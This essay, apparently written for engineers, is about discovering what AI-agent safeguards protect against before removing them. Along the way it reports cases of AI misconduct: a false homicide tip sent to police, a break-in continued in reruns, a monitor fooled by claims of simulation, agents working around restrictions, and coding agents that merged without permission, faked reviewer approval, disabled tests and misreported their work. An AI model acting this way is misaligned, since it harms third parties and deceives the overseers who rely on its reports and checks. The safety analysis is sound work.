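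Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account that the model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model gave no name or contact details in the tip.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police knew nothing about the tip until the company told them on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable".

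The model's judgement failed, its instructions had a gap, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the tip for ten weeks. A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control kept a false witness statement from reaching the detectives. Blocking such a statement was at most partly the filter's purpose, since people use spam filters mainly to keep advertising and other junk from burying real messages.

The filter may have reacted to the missing name and contact details. If so, the ban on entering personal data, presumably meant to protect privacy, helped make the tip look like junk. With looser instructions, the model might have invented a witness with a name and a telephone number. The police also have a good reason to fix a filter that discards anonymous tips, because someone who saw a murder may be afraid to give their name. If they fixed it, they would receive more real tips, but also more invented ones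 from AI agents.

The spam label also helped hide the problem. A detective who read the tip might have wondered where it came from, and Anthropic might have heard about it in July.

A second case in the same disclosure may be similar. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, and that officials processed none of them. If that was because the applications were incomplete, the protection came from the agents' failure to finish the form, and a more capable agent would have removed it by filling in every field.

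During Anthropic's tests, an internal research model broke into another company's systems and stopped as soon as it identified them as real, but this may have been luck rather than good judgement. Anthropic checked by resampling, which means restarting the model from a point in the record to see what it does the next time, and in most of these reruns the model continued the attack. A team can use the same check on its own near misses. If the agent stops in nineteen of twenty reruns, whatever stops it is probably lasting, but if it stops in only three, the team shouldn't rely on it to stop again.

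The question leads people to whatever stopped the harm first, but other protection may have come after it. Detectives who received the tip would presumably have checked it before acting, and might have found that it led nowhere. Investigators should therefore also ask what would have happened next if the first protection had failed. Otherwise they will overrate the filter and never learn about the detectives' checks.

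### Replaying old transcripts

A team can use replay even when no one has noticed a near miss. When Anthropic replayed its break-ins, it ran safeguards over incidents it already knew about. To search for incidental protection, a team would run all its controls, including those built for unrelated purposes, over a large sample of ordinary transcripts. It would then read what each control would have blocked and compare that with the control's stated purpose. If a filter meant to keep customers' addresses out of the logs also blocks an agent from posting passwords, the team has found protection it would lose by retiring the filter.

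Agents' ordinary work provides plenty of examples to study. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 real sessions for instances of programming agents evading monitoring or overstating success. Severe cases of each appeared in around 2 percent of sessions, or roughly 170. Some agents merged changes into the main version of a project without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others switched off tests after reasoning that they shouldn't do so.

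In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. Anyone who replays controls over transcripts should therefore judge the agent by its commands, not its summary. An approval step that exists only as an instruction to the agent is also weak evidence of protection, since the agent can claim approval it doesn't have. A permission that the agent can't change is stronger evidence.

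Searching old transcripts can also uncover near misses that nobody noticed when they happened. Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models and found several mistakes in its sandbox setup. Models had made use of these mistakes, but none had compromised an outside system. A reviewer could ask in each case what had stopped the model from going further.

The reliability of a replay depends on the information that the control receives. After a faulty change to Claude Code, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the change again. The reviewer found the fault when it used Opus 4.7 and could read all the relevant code, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. An engineer who replayed the change with the older model could have concluded that no code review would have helped.

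Records of an agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless.

A larger problem is that a transcript records only what the agent did. If a control would have blocked the fortieth action, nobody can tell from the record what the agent would have tried instead. Anthropic described most of the misbehaviour it disclosed in October as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. For example, Mythos 5 looked for another email provider when it couldn't pay for a phone number. Counting every block as a harm prevented therefore overstates a control's value. Resampling helps here too, because a team can insert the block into the record and let the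 agent continue from there in a sandbox.

Some incidental protections can't be tested by rerunning them over transcripts. Anthropic could not have run the Philadelphia police's spam filter over its own transcripts, and no program can reproduce an approver's chance suspicion on a particular day.

### Removal tests

Engineers can learn what a control does more directly by switching it off in an isolated copy of the system and repeating the same work, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did with past fixes for his agents. The results depend heavily on what they measure.

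Anthropic discovered through tests of this kind that its word limit was doing harm. Engineers removed lines from Claude Code's instructions to see what each line did, using a wider range of tests than before the release. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The earlier tests had shown nothing in several weeks, so running them for longer probably wouldn't have helped. The same procedure would also reveal a line that prevents harm.

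#### Overlapping protection

Removing controls one at a time can miss protection that overlaps. Suppose an agent attempts 100 forbidden deletions during a test, and an approval step and a set of read-only credentials would each stop all of them. When engineers switch off either control alone, the other still blocks every deletion. Both test results are correct, but they make each control look useless against deletions. If the engineers then retire both, all 100 deletions succeed.

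To catch this, they would have to test controls in pairs. Testing ten controls one at a time takes 10 tests, but testing every pair takes 45 (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Testing them in threes would take another 120, and testing every on/off combination would take 1,024.

Each test also needs enough runs. The invented company's agent attempted a forbidden deletion once in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, engineers need about 6,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. The single tests would therefore take 60,000 runs and the pairs 270,000, or more than two years of the company's normal work. Engineers could use fewer runs by giving the agent tasks that make forbidden deletions more likely, but then they couldn't tell how often it would attempt them in normal use.

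The engineers can run fewer tests by first switching off all ten controls in the isolated copy and seeing what gets through. They then switch on each control by itself, which takes ten more tests. In the example, this would show that the approval step and the credentials can each stop the deletions alone. It would miss controls that work only together, such as a log and an alarm that depends on it. Removing one control at a time catches those, because the harm gets through when either is missing. Both sets of tests, plus one with everything on and one with everything off, come to 22. They can still miss more complicated combinations, but far fewer than the removals alone would.

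In one real case, Anthropic found that its word limit hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the instructions, so testing the limit under different instructions might have shown no harm.

#### When the test differs from what users run

On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to make sessions cheaper to resume after more than an hour's break, by clearing the model's old reasoning once. Because of a mistake, the program kept clearing the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful.

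According to Anthropic, the mistake got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own use of the program. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and many tests never leave a session idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how messages queue on the server. The other, the change to the display of reasoning, hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. It has since decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version.

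A removal test can mislead for the same reason. Engineers who switch off a control in an internal version may see no harm because something else in that version is preventing it. If the control is then removed for customers who lack that other protection, they will be unprotected. The test should match the customers' program, settings, session lengths and breaks between sessions, and someone should list every experiment running at the time.

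The agent may also behave differently in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. In the tests, agents doing long tasks met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the explanation was right or wrong.

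A removal test could therefore exaggerate the harm that a control prevents, because the agent has misunderstood what the engineers want. Exaggerating the harm is less dangerous than understating it, since people then keep a control they could have retired. But this evidence comes from six models in one company's tests, and the error may not always go in this direction. Engineers can reduce the error by reading what the agent wrote about the task's purpose and excluding runs in which it guessed wrong.

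Isolation also has a drawback. After its disclosures in October, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This protects strangers from the tests and is plainly right for now. But engineers will have to build imitations of the websites an agent might visit, and few would think to include a police tip form.

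### When a control fails on its own

Controls sometimes disappear unexpectedly in real use, and people can then learn things that no isolated test would show. During Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025, some customers redirected visitors around Cloudflare to get their sites back, and so lost its filtering of attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) called the result an impromptu test of how easily intruders could get in.

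Cloudflare filters attacks such as SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page, such as a search box, and a carelessly written site runs them. Aaron Turner of IANS Research, a security research firm, told Krebs on Security that a customer's developers might have been lazy about preventing SQL injection because Cloudflare stopped such attacks before they reached the site. The filtering was deliberate, but it could mask faults in the customers' own programs. A customer that used Cloudflare mainly to deliver its pages quickly may not have known how much it depended on the filter.

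Turner said that several well-known sites had bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. One company he was working with saw a huge increase in its log volume, which showed that Cloudflare had been blocking a lot of traffic. The company was still trying to work out how much of that traffic was real attacks and how much was noise. Turner also advised companies to check whether an intruder had got in during the bypass and stayed after the filtering came back.

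Nicole Scott of the security firm Replica Cyber suggested that customers ask afterwards, among other things, which protections people had switched off or bypassed and for how long, who had approved the emergency changes, and whether those changes had since become permanent. The last question is important because a protection that was meant to be off only briefly stays off if nobody reverses the bypass.

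A company that runs AI agents has similar gaps when the person who approves changes goes on holiday and a deputy accepts everything, when a monitor crashes overnight, or when someone lifts a spending limit for a product launch and forgets to restore it. The team should record when each gap began and ended, keep the full logs, and compare what the agent did before, during and after. It should also look for lasting effects, such as a new account or a scheduled job that the agent created during the gap.

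Attacks during a gap aren't always typical. Turner pointed out that criminals already watching an online shop could see from public internet records that it had left Cloudflare, and would launch new attacks. A company could then overestimate how much the filter stops on a normal day.

With agents, a gap is more likely to be too short. If the invented company lost its approval step for eight hours, its agent would complete about 110 runs in that time. If the agent attempts a forbidden deletion once in 2,000 runs, the chance of even one attempt during the gap is only about 5 percent. By the rule of three, eight hours without an attempt rule out only rates above about 1 in 37 runs. A rate of 1 in 37 would mean about 270 deletions a month without the approval step.

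## Recording it and deciding when a safeguard can go

Next year, an engineer who proposes dropping an approval step probably won't have read this year's test results. One way to get them to that engineer in time is to keep a register, a list of controls that records what each one does besides its official job. The register described here draws on practices in chemical plants, nuclear clean-up and system safety, but it is not an established standard.

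### A register for an AI agent

Suppose the invented company, whose agent makes 10,000 runs a month, also ends every run after 200 steps and is trying the agent out on its customer database with a read-only login. Its register might contain three entries, shown here as columns.

| Field | Approval prompt | Step limit | Read-only credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A person approves each change to the software | A run ends after 200 steps | The agent's database login can't change records |
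| Stated purpose | Keeping the code readable | Stopping endless loops and limiting the bill | Keeping a trial from changing real data |
| Other hazards it covers | Forbidden deletions | Long attacks by a hijacked agent | Damage by a hijacked agent |
| Evidence | Approvers rejected 29 deletions in 60,000 runs and missed none | In a replay of four simulated attacks, the limit ended three before any harm | With write access in an isolated copy, the agent obeyed planted instructions to alter records in 6 of 40 runs |
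| Event that would end it | A new model writes code clean enough to accept unread | Models stop looping or become much cheaper | The trial succeeds |
| Owner | The engineer who restores lost files | The head of security | The database administrator |
| Successor | A 30-day recycle bin that the agent can't empty | None yet | A login that can change only the records a task needs |
| Last test | October 2026: approvers rejected 49 of 50 planted deletions | Never, outside the replay | November 2026: the database refused all 20 attempted changes |

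The entries for other hazards and evidence come from near misses, replays and removal tests. The owner should be someone who would have to deal with the other hazard, because the manager who pays for the approvers' time has a reason to find the approval step unnecessary.

The people who cause the event that ends the protection may never open the register, so the company also needs a warning at the control itself. This could be a comment beside the setting, or an automatic check that requests the owner's approval when anyone changes it.

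The entry for the step limit is the weakest, because it is based on only four simulated attacks and the limit has no replacement. Recording the lack of a replacement is still useful, because anyone who wants to raise the limit can see that the company has no other protection ready against long attacks.

### Treating a removal as a change

OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency, has a rule for managing changes at plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time it needs and who must authorise it.

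Removing something counts as a change, and the Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), guidance for inspectors from the European Commission's scientific service, covers removals as well as substitutions. Marsh's *Management of change*, a paper from the insurance broker, applies the process explicitly to safeguards and describes the 1987 accident at the Grangemouth refinery. Liquid in a drum normally held back high-pressure gas, but the gas broke through into a vessel too weak to hold it. The vessel burst, killing one person and scattering pieces of up to three tonnes over more than a kilometre. Long before the accident, somebody had apparently disconnected one of the drum's low-level indicators, and nobody had assessed the risk.

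A review like this would at least make someone stop before dropping the approval step. Its question about safety and health is broad enough to include forbidden deletions, but reviewers are unlikely to think of them without the prompt that the register provides.

OSHA exempts "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. The Joint Research Centre treats a part that isn't identical to the original as a change. By that standard a new version of a model is a change, though it can look like a replacement in kind because the company calls it in the same way and keeps its own settings. The company should therefore reread the whole register whenever it upgrades the model, even if nobody has proposed removing anything.

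### Conditions for stepping out of a control

At old nuclear sites, controls lose their purpose as workers take the hazardous material away, but seeking formal approval to remove each control would be slow. The 2005 edition of the US Department of Energy's *Documented Safety Analysis for Decommissioning and Environmental Restoration Projects*, replaced by a new edition in 2016, let a contractor agree with the department in advance on the conditions for "stepping out" of a control. When a condition was met, the contractor only had to verify this and notify the department.

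DOE wanted the hazard analysis to support these conditions, and gave three criteria for retiring a control:

- The hazardous condition is no longer present.
- The hazardous substance has changed into a form that disperses less easily.
- The substance is gone, or so little remains that a release would no longer be a concern.

DOE added that stepping out of a control does not necessarily mean switching it off, because people may still need it for uses beyond the one in the safety documents, such as protecting lives or responding to an emergency. It also mentioned further measures after a control is retired, such as an increased fire watch.

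The criteria still wouldn't catch every lapse. The noise rule at the loading bay would meet the first criterion as soon as the quiet compressor arrived, because the noise hazard would be gone. To preserve incidental protection, the criteria have to cover every hazard listed in the entry.

The choice of condition also affects how long the company has to wait. Suppose it accepts losing data once every ten months, as it does with the approval step. If it relied only on the agent's good behaviour, the company could tolerate at most one attempted forbidden deletion in 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, it would need 300,000 runs without an attempt to be confident the rate was that low, which would take two and a half years.

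A condition on the successor is easier to check. The recycle bin must save at least 98 percent of what the agent deletes. If it saves everything in 150 test deletions, and those deletions resemble real ones, the company can be 95 percent confident that the bin meets this condition.

### Monitoring assumptions

Conditions agreed in advance can go out of date. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposed monitoring the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. For each assumption, somebody writes down how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Leveson recommends planning the response beforehand because people tend to deny or explain away a warning once it arrives.

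She uses "signposts" for foreseeable changes that should trigger a planned response, such as a management-of-change review. The ending event in the register is a signpost. The successor is one of her "hedging actions", which prepare for the failure of an assumption.

A collision over Überlingen in Germany in 2002 shows why an entry needs an owner and a test date. Airliners carry a device that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers assumed that pilots would obey it even if an air traffic controller told them otherwise, and that airlines would train them to do so. According to Leveson, for a long time the airline involved had not provided this training. Apparently either nobody was responsible for checking the training, or whoever was responsible wasn't checking it.

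Changing one control can also disable another. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, staff turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical at a safe temperature, most likely to save money. They raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. The chemical escaped in 1984, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. When the invented company changes a control, it should check whether any other entry depends on that control.

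Leveson prefers to ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than how likely it is to fail, because estimates of likelihood are often badly wrong. The makers of the Boeing 787 assumed one battery incident in ten million flight hours, and two happened in the first 52,000 hours. Her question is easy to answer for incidental protection. The assumption that a person will read every change will fail if the company succeeds, because the company is trying to make that reading unnecessary.

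Her method starts from assumptions that engineers made or can derive by analysing hazards. Nobody at the company assumed that approvers would stop deletions, so someone has to discover this protection before anyone can monitor it.

### What Chesterton's fence leaves out

Set out as an argument, Chesterton's fence goes roughly like this:

1. People seldom build things for no reason, so a control that nobody can explain may have a use.
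2. Removing a useful control may be costly.
3. Finding out why people built it usually costs less.
4. Therefore, find the reason before removing it.

This is sensible, and it leaves room for change, so it isn't a defence of tradition for its own sake. Someone who finds the reason for the fence and sees that it no longer applies may take the fence down. Anthropic's engineers removed their sampling workaround on that basis.

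The first premise wrongly treats the builders' reason for a control as a guide to its use, since incidental protection has nothing to do with that reason. A better premise would be that any long-running control may be preventing harm its builders never considered. Logs and tests are more likely than the control's history to show what would get through without it.

The drawback of this question is that a search for effects could go on forever, whereas a search for a reason ends when someone finds it. A team that insisted on finishing the search for effects would never remove anything, so the effort has to depend on how bad the harm could be and how easily people could undo it. An engineer who wants to delete a line about the agent's tone of voice can probably just delete it and watch what happens. A credential that prevents permanent changes to customers' records deserves several weeks of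 tests before anyone removes it.

### Let it go, replace it or make it official

Once hazard A is gone and the register lists hazard B, the company can remove the protection, replace it, or formally adopt it as a safeguard.

Letting a safeguard go can be the right decision. If approvers spend two minutes on each run, the approval step takes about 333 hours a month. Without it, the agent would complete five forbidden deletions a month, and if an engineer can undo each in an hour, repairs would take only five hours. The calculation changes if one of the deleted folders might be a customer's only copy. The experts who let smallpox vaccination end knew they were giving up protection against mpox. A company that makes this kind of choice should write down how much harm it expects and have someone keep measuring it.

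Replacement worked for diesel, where additives restored the lubrication that the old fuel had provided. The replacement should be running before the old control is removed, but results from the overlap can mislead. If approvers reject nearly every forbidden deletion, hardly any reach the recycle bin, so a month without problems is little evidence that the bin works, and the company has to test it separately.

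Making the protection official means keeping the control because it guards against hazard B, as GitLab did with its hourly snapshots. Programmers have recently done the same with slow updates.

#### Dependency cooldowns

Most software depends on packages, pieces of code that other people publish in public registries. A program called a package manager downloads them. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can release a malicious version, and automatic tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. Projects that update slowly often escape, because by the time they update, somebody has found the malicious version.

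Slow updating is usually a fault because it leaves known security holes open, and update tools exist partly to prevent it. Some tools also offered a delay, but not necessarily for security. In June 2019 Depfu, a service that proposes updates, added an option to hold new releases for a few days to a month. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), Depfu presented this as a way to send programmers fewer proposals, and the protection against poisoned releases was a side effect.

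In November 2025 William Woodruff argued for a deliberate delay, or cooldown. In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the attacker's window of opportunity lasted less than a week, so waiting seven days would have protected most users. Among JavaScript package managers, pnpm and Yarn added a cooldown setting in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. The main Python installers have one too. Dependabot, which proposes updates on GitHub, now waits three days unless a project opts out. The attacks have continued. *Dependency cooldowns* describes one campaign that ran from March to June 2026 and affected, among others, one of Microsoft's Python packages.

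Once the delay, called a cooldown, had an official purpose, programmers could adapt it to that purpose. Updating slowly holds back repairs as well as malicious releases, but Dependabot lets security updates through at once. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, drops the wait if the installed version has a known flaw. Programmers can also audit cooldowns with a tool called zizmor, which warns when a project's Dependabot settings have no cooldown or one shorter than seven days.

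Making a delay official doesn't guarantee that it works. For GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for building and testing software, Dependabot counts the delay from the day a programmer committed the code. A version committed 100 days ago but released yesterday would therefore pass a seven-day cooldown, as *package managers need to cool down* points out. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates of its extensions by only two hours, and it doesn't delay an update when a user clicks the update button.

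The delay could also become less effective as more people use it. The attacks Woodruff describes happened at a time when many projects installed new versions immediately, and some of those projects may have helped expose the attacks. Security companies can scan a new package without using it in a product, but they may miss code that does harm only in real use. If everyone waits seven days, such code could go unnoticed for that long. Attackers could also write code that does nothing for the first week. A project that relies on a cooldown should therefore check from time to time how quickly people are finding new attacks.

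### Old controls cost money and clutter systems

All this could encourage people to keep controls they would be better off without. *I Found 85 Problems in My Agent* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes the resulting clutter in a personal AI agent that Pawel Jozefiak had been building for about ten months. After he had cleaned up the agent's 18 core documents, a wider search of its other files found 85 outdated items, such as descriptions of tools he had stopped using. Many of these were loaded into every session, where they used up tokens and buried the instructions that mattered. One of the core documents told the agent to log in to a critical system with a password, but the system accepted only cryptographic keys. Jozefiak hadn't noticed because a new model, Claude Fable 5, worked around the wrong instructions.

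Clutter is a good reason to delete things, but most of the 85 items were descriptions rather than controls, and a note about a tool that no longer exists is very unlikely to be protecting anyone. Jozefiak had the agent check each statement in the core documents against the live system, for example by testing whether a command still ran. That is enough for a description, but checking an instruction that limits what the agent does also requires asking what would happen without it.

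The register can become cluttered. Before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 safety measurements every month, but according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident. She and her colleagues later analysed the shuttle programme's new safety organisation and listed 250 risks, most of which did not need continual assessment. A company could keep its list short by entering only controls that can stop an action whose harm would be serious or hard to undo.

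### Extra layers can create new dangers

Keeping more safeguards doesn't always make a system safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons. One failure, such as a traitor in their ranks, can defeat all the guards. Guards may leave the work to one another, which Sagan called social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

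Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the argument about shirking depends on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each of n guards has a probability e of stopping an attack, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one stops it is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Two guards then have an 84 percent chance of stopping the attack, four have only a 76 percent chance, and six have no chance.

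Bunn changed one assumption so that each additional guard multiplied the others' effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting from it. With five guards, the total then reaches about 92 percent, and adding more guards reduces it only gradually. With a multiplier of 0.95, the total approaches 100 percent and stays there for much larger forces. No public data showed which version was closest to the truth, so Bunn took Sagan's argument as a warning to think carefully, not as proof that more guards do harm. He recommended using data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses using a simulation, but that result also depends on the model's assumptions.

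The same thing could happen with an AI agent. Suppose the invented company adds a classifier that catches 80 percent of forbidden deletions. If the approvers relax because of it and the share they catch falls from 98 to 85 percent, 3 percent of forbidden deletions get past both (0.15 × 0.2), compared with 2 percent before.

Writing down incidental protection could have a similar effect. An engineer who reads in the register that the approvers stop deletions might give the agent wider permissions. The best reply is Bunn's, which here means that the company should keep planting test deletions after it has written the entry, to see whether the approvers still catch them. A register also doesn't oblige anyone to add safeguards. If the recycle bin replaces the approval step, the company has as many safeguards as before.

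### No register can list what nobody has imagined

Engineers who work on self-driving cars have had to accept that their lists will be incomplete. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold. If a measurement crosses its threshold, a claim in the safety case is false. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) object that there may be no sufficient set of indicators in a complex and changing world. They suggest adding an indicator that flags every loss that happened without a warning from any of the more detailed indicators.

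A company could do the same with its register by counting the harms and near misses that no entry had predicted. If there were four in a year, the company would know that its register was poor and could look for what the four had in common, but only after they had happened.

Removing a control in stages gives some protection even against hazards that nobody has thought of, because people only have to notice that something has gone wrong. The Joint Research Centre's rules for temporary changes suit a trial removal well. The change has a fixed time limit, somebody checks that the limit is respected, and any extension requires new approval. At the end, staff either verify that they have restored the original condition or put the new one through a full review.

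The invented company could drop the approval step for a tenth of its runs. It should then expect one forbidden deletion every two months, instead of the five a month it would expect if it dropped the step for every run. The other runs would still use the step, so engineers could restore it everywhere within minutes. However, the company would need 6,000 runs without the step to be fairly sure of seeing even one attempt, which would take about six months.

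Removing a safeguard in stages fails when the harm spreads beyond the stage, as it did at Cloudflare, or appears slowly. A six-month trial of ending smallpox vaccination would have shown no harm, because the population took decades to lose its immunity. For a safeguard like that, someone has to keep measuring hazard B for years after the trial.
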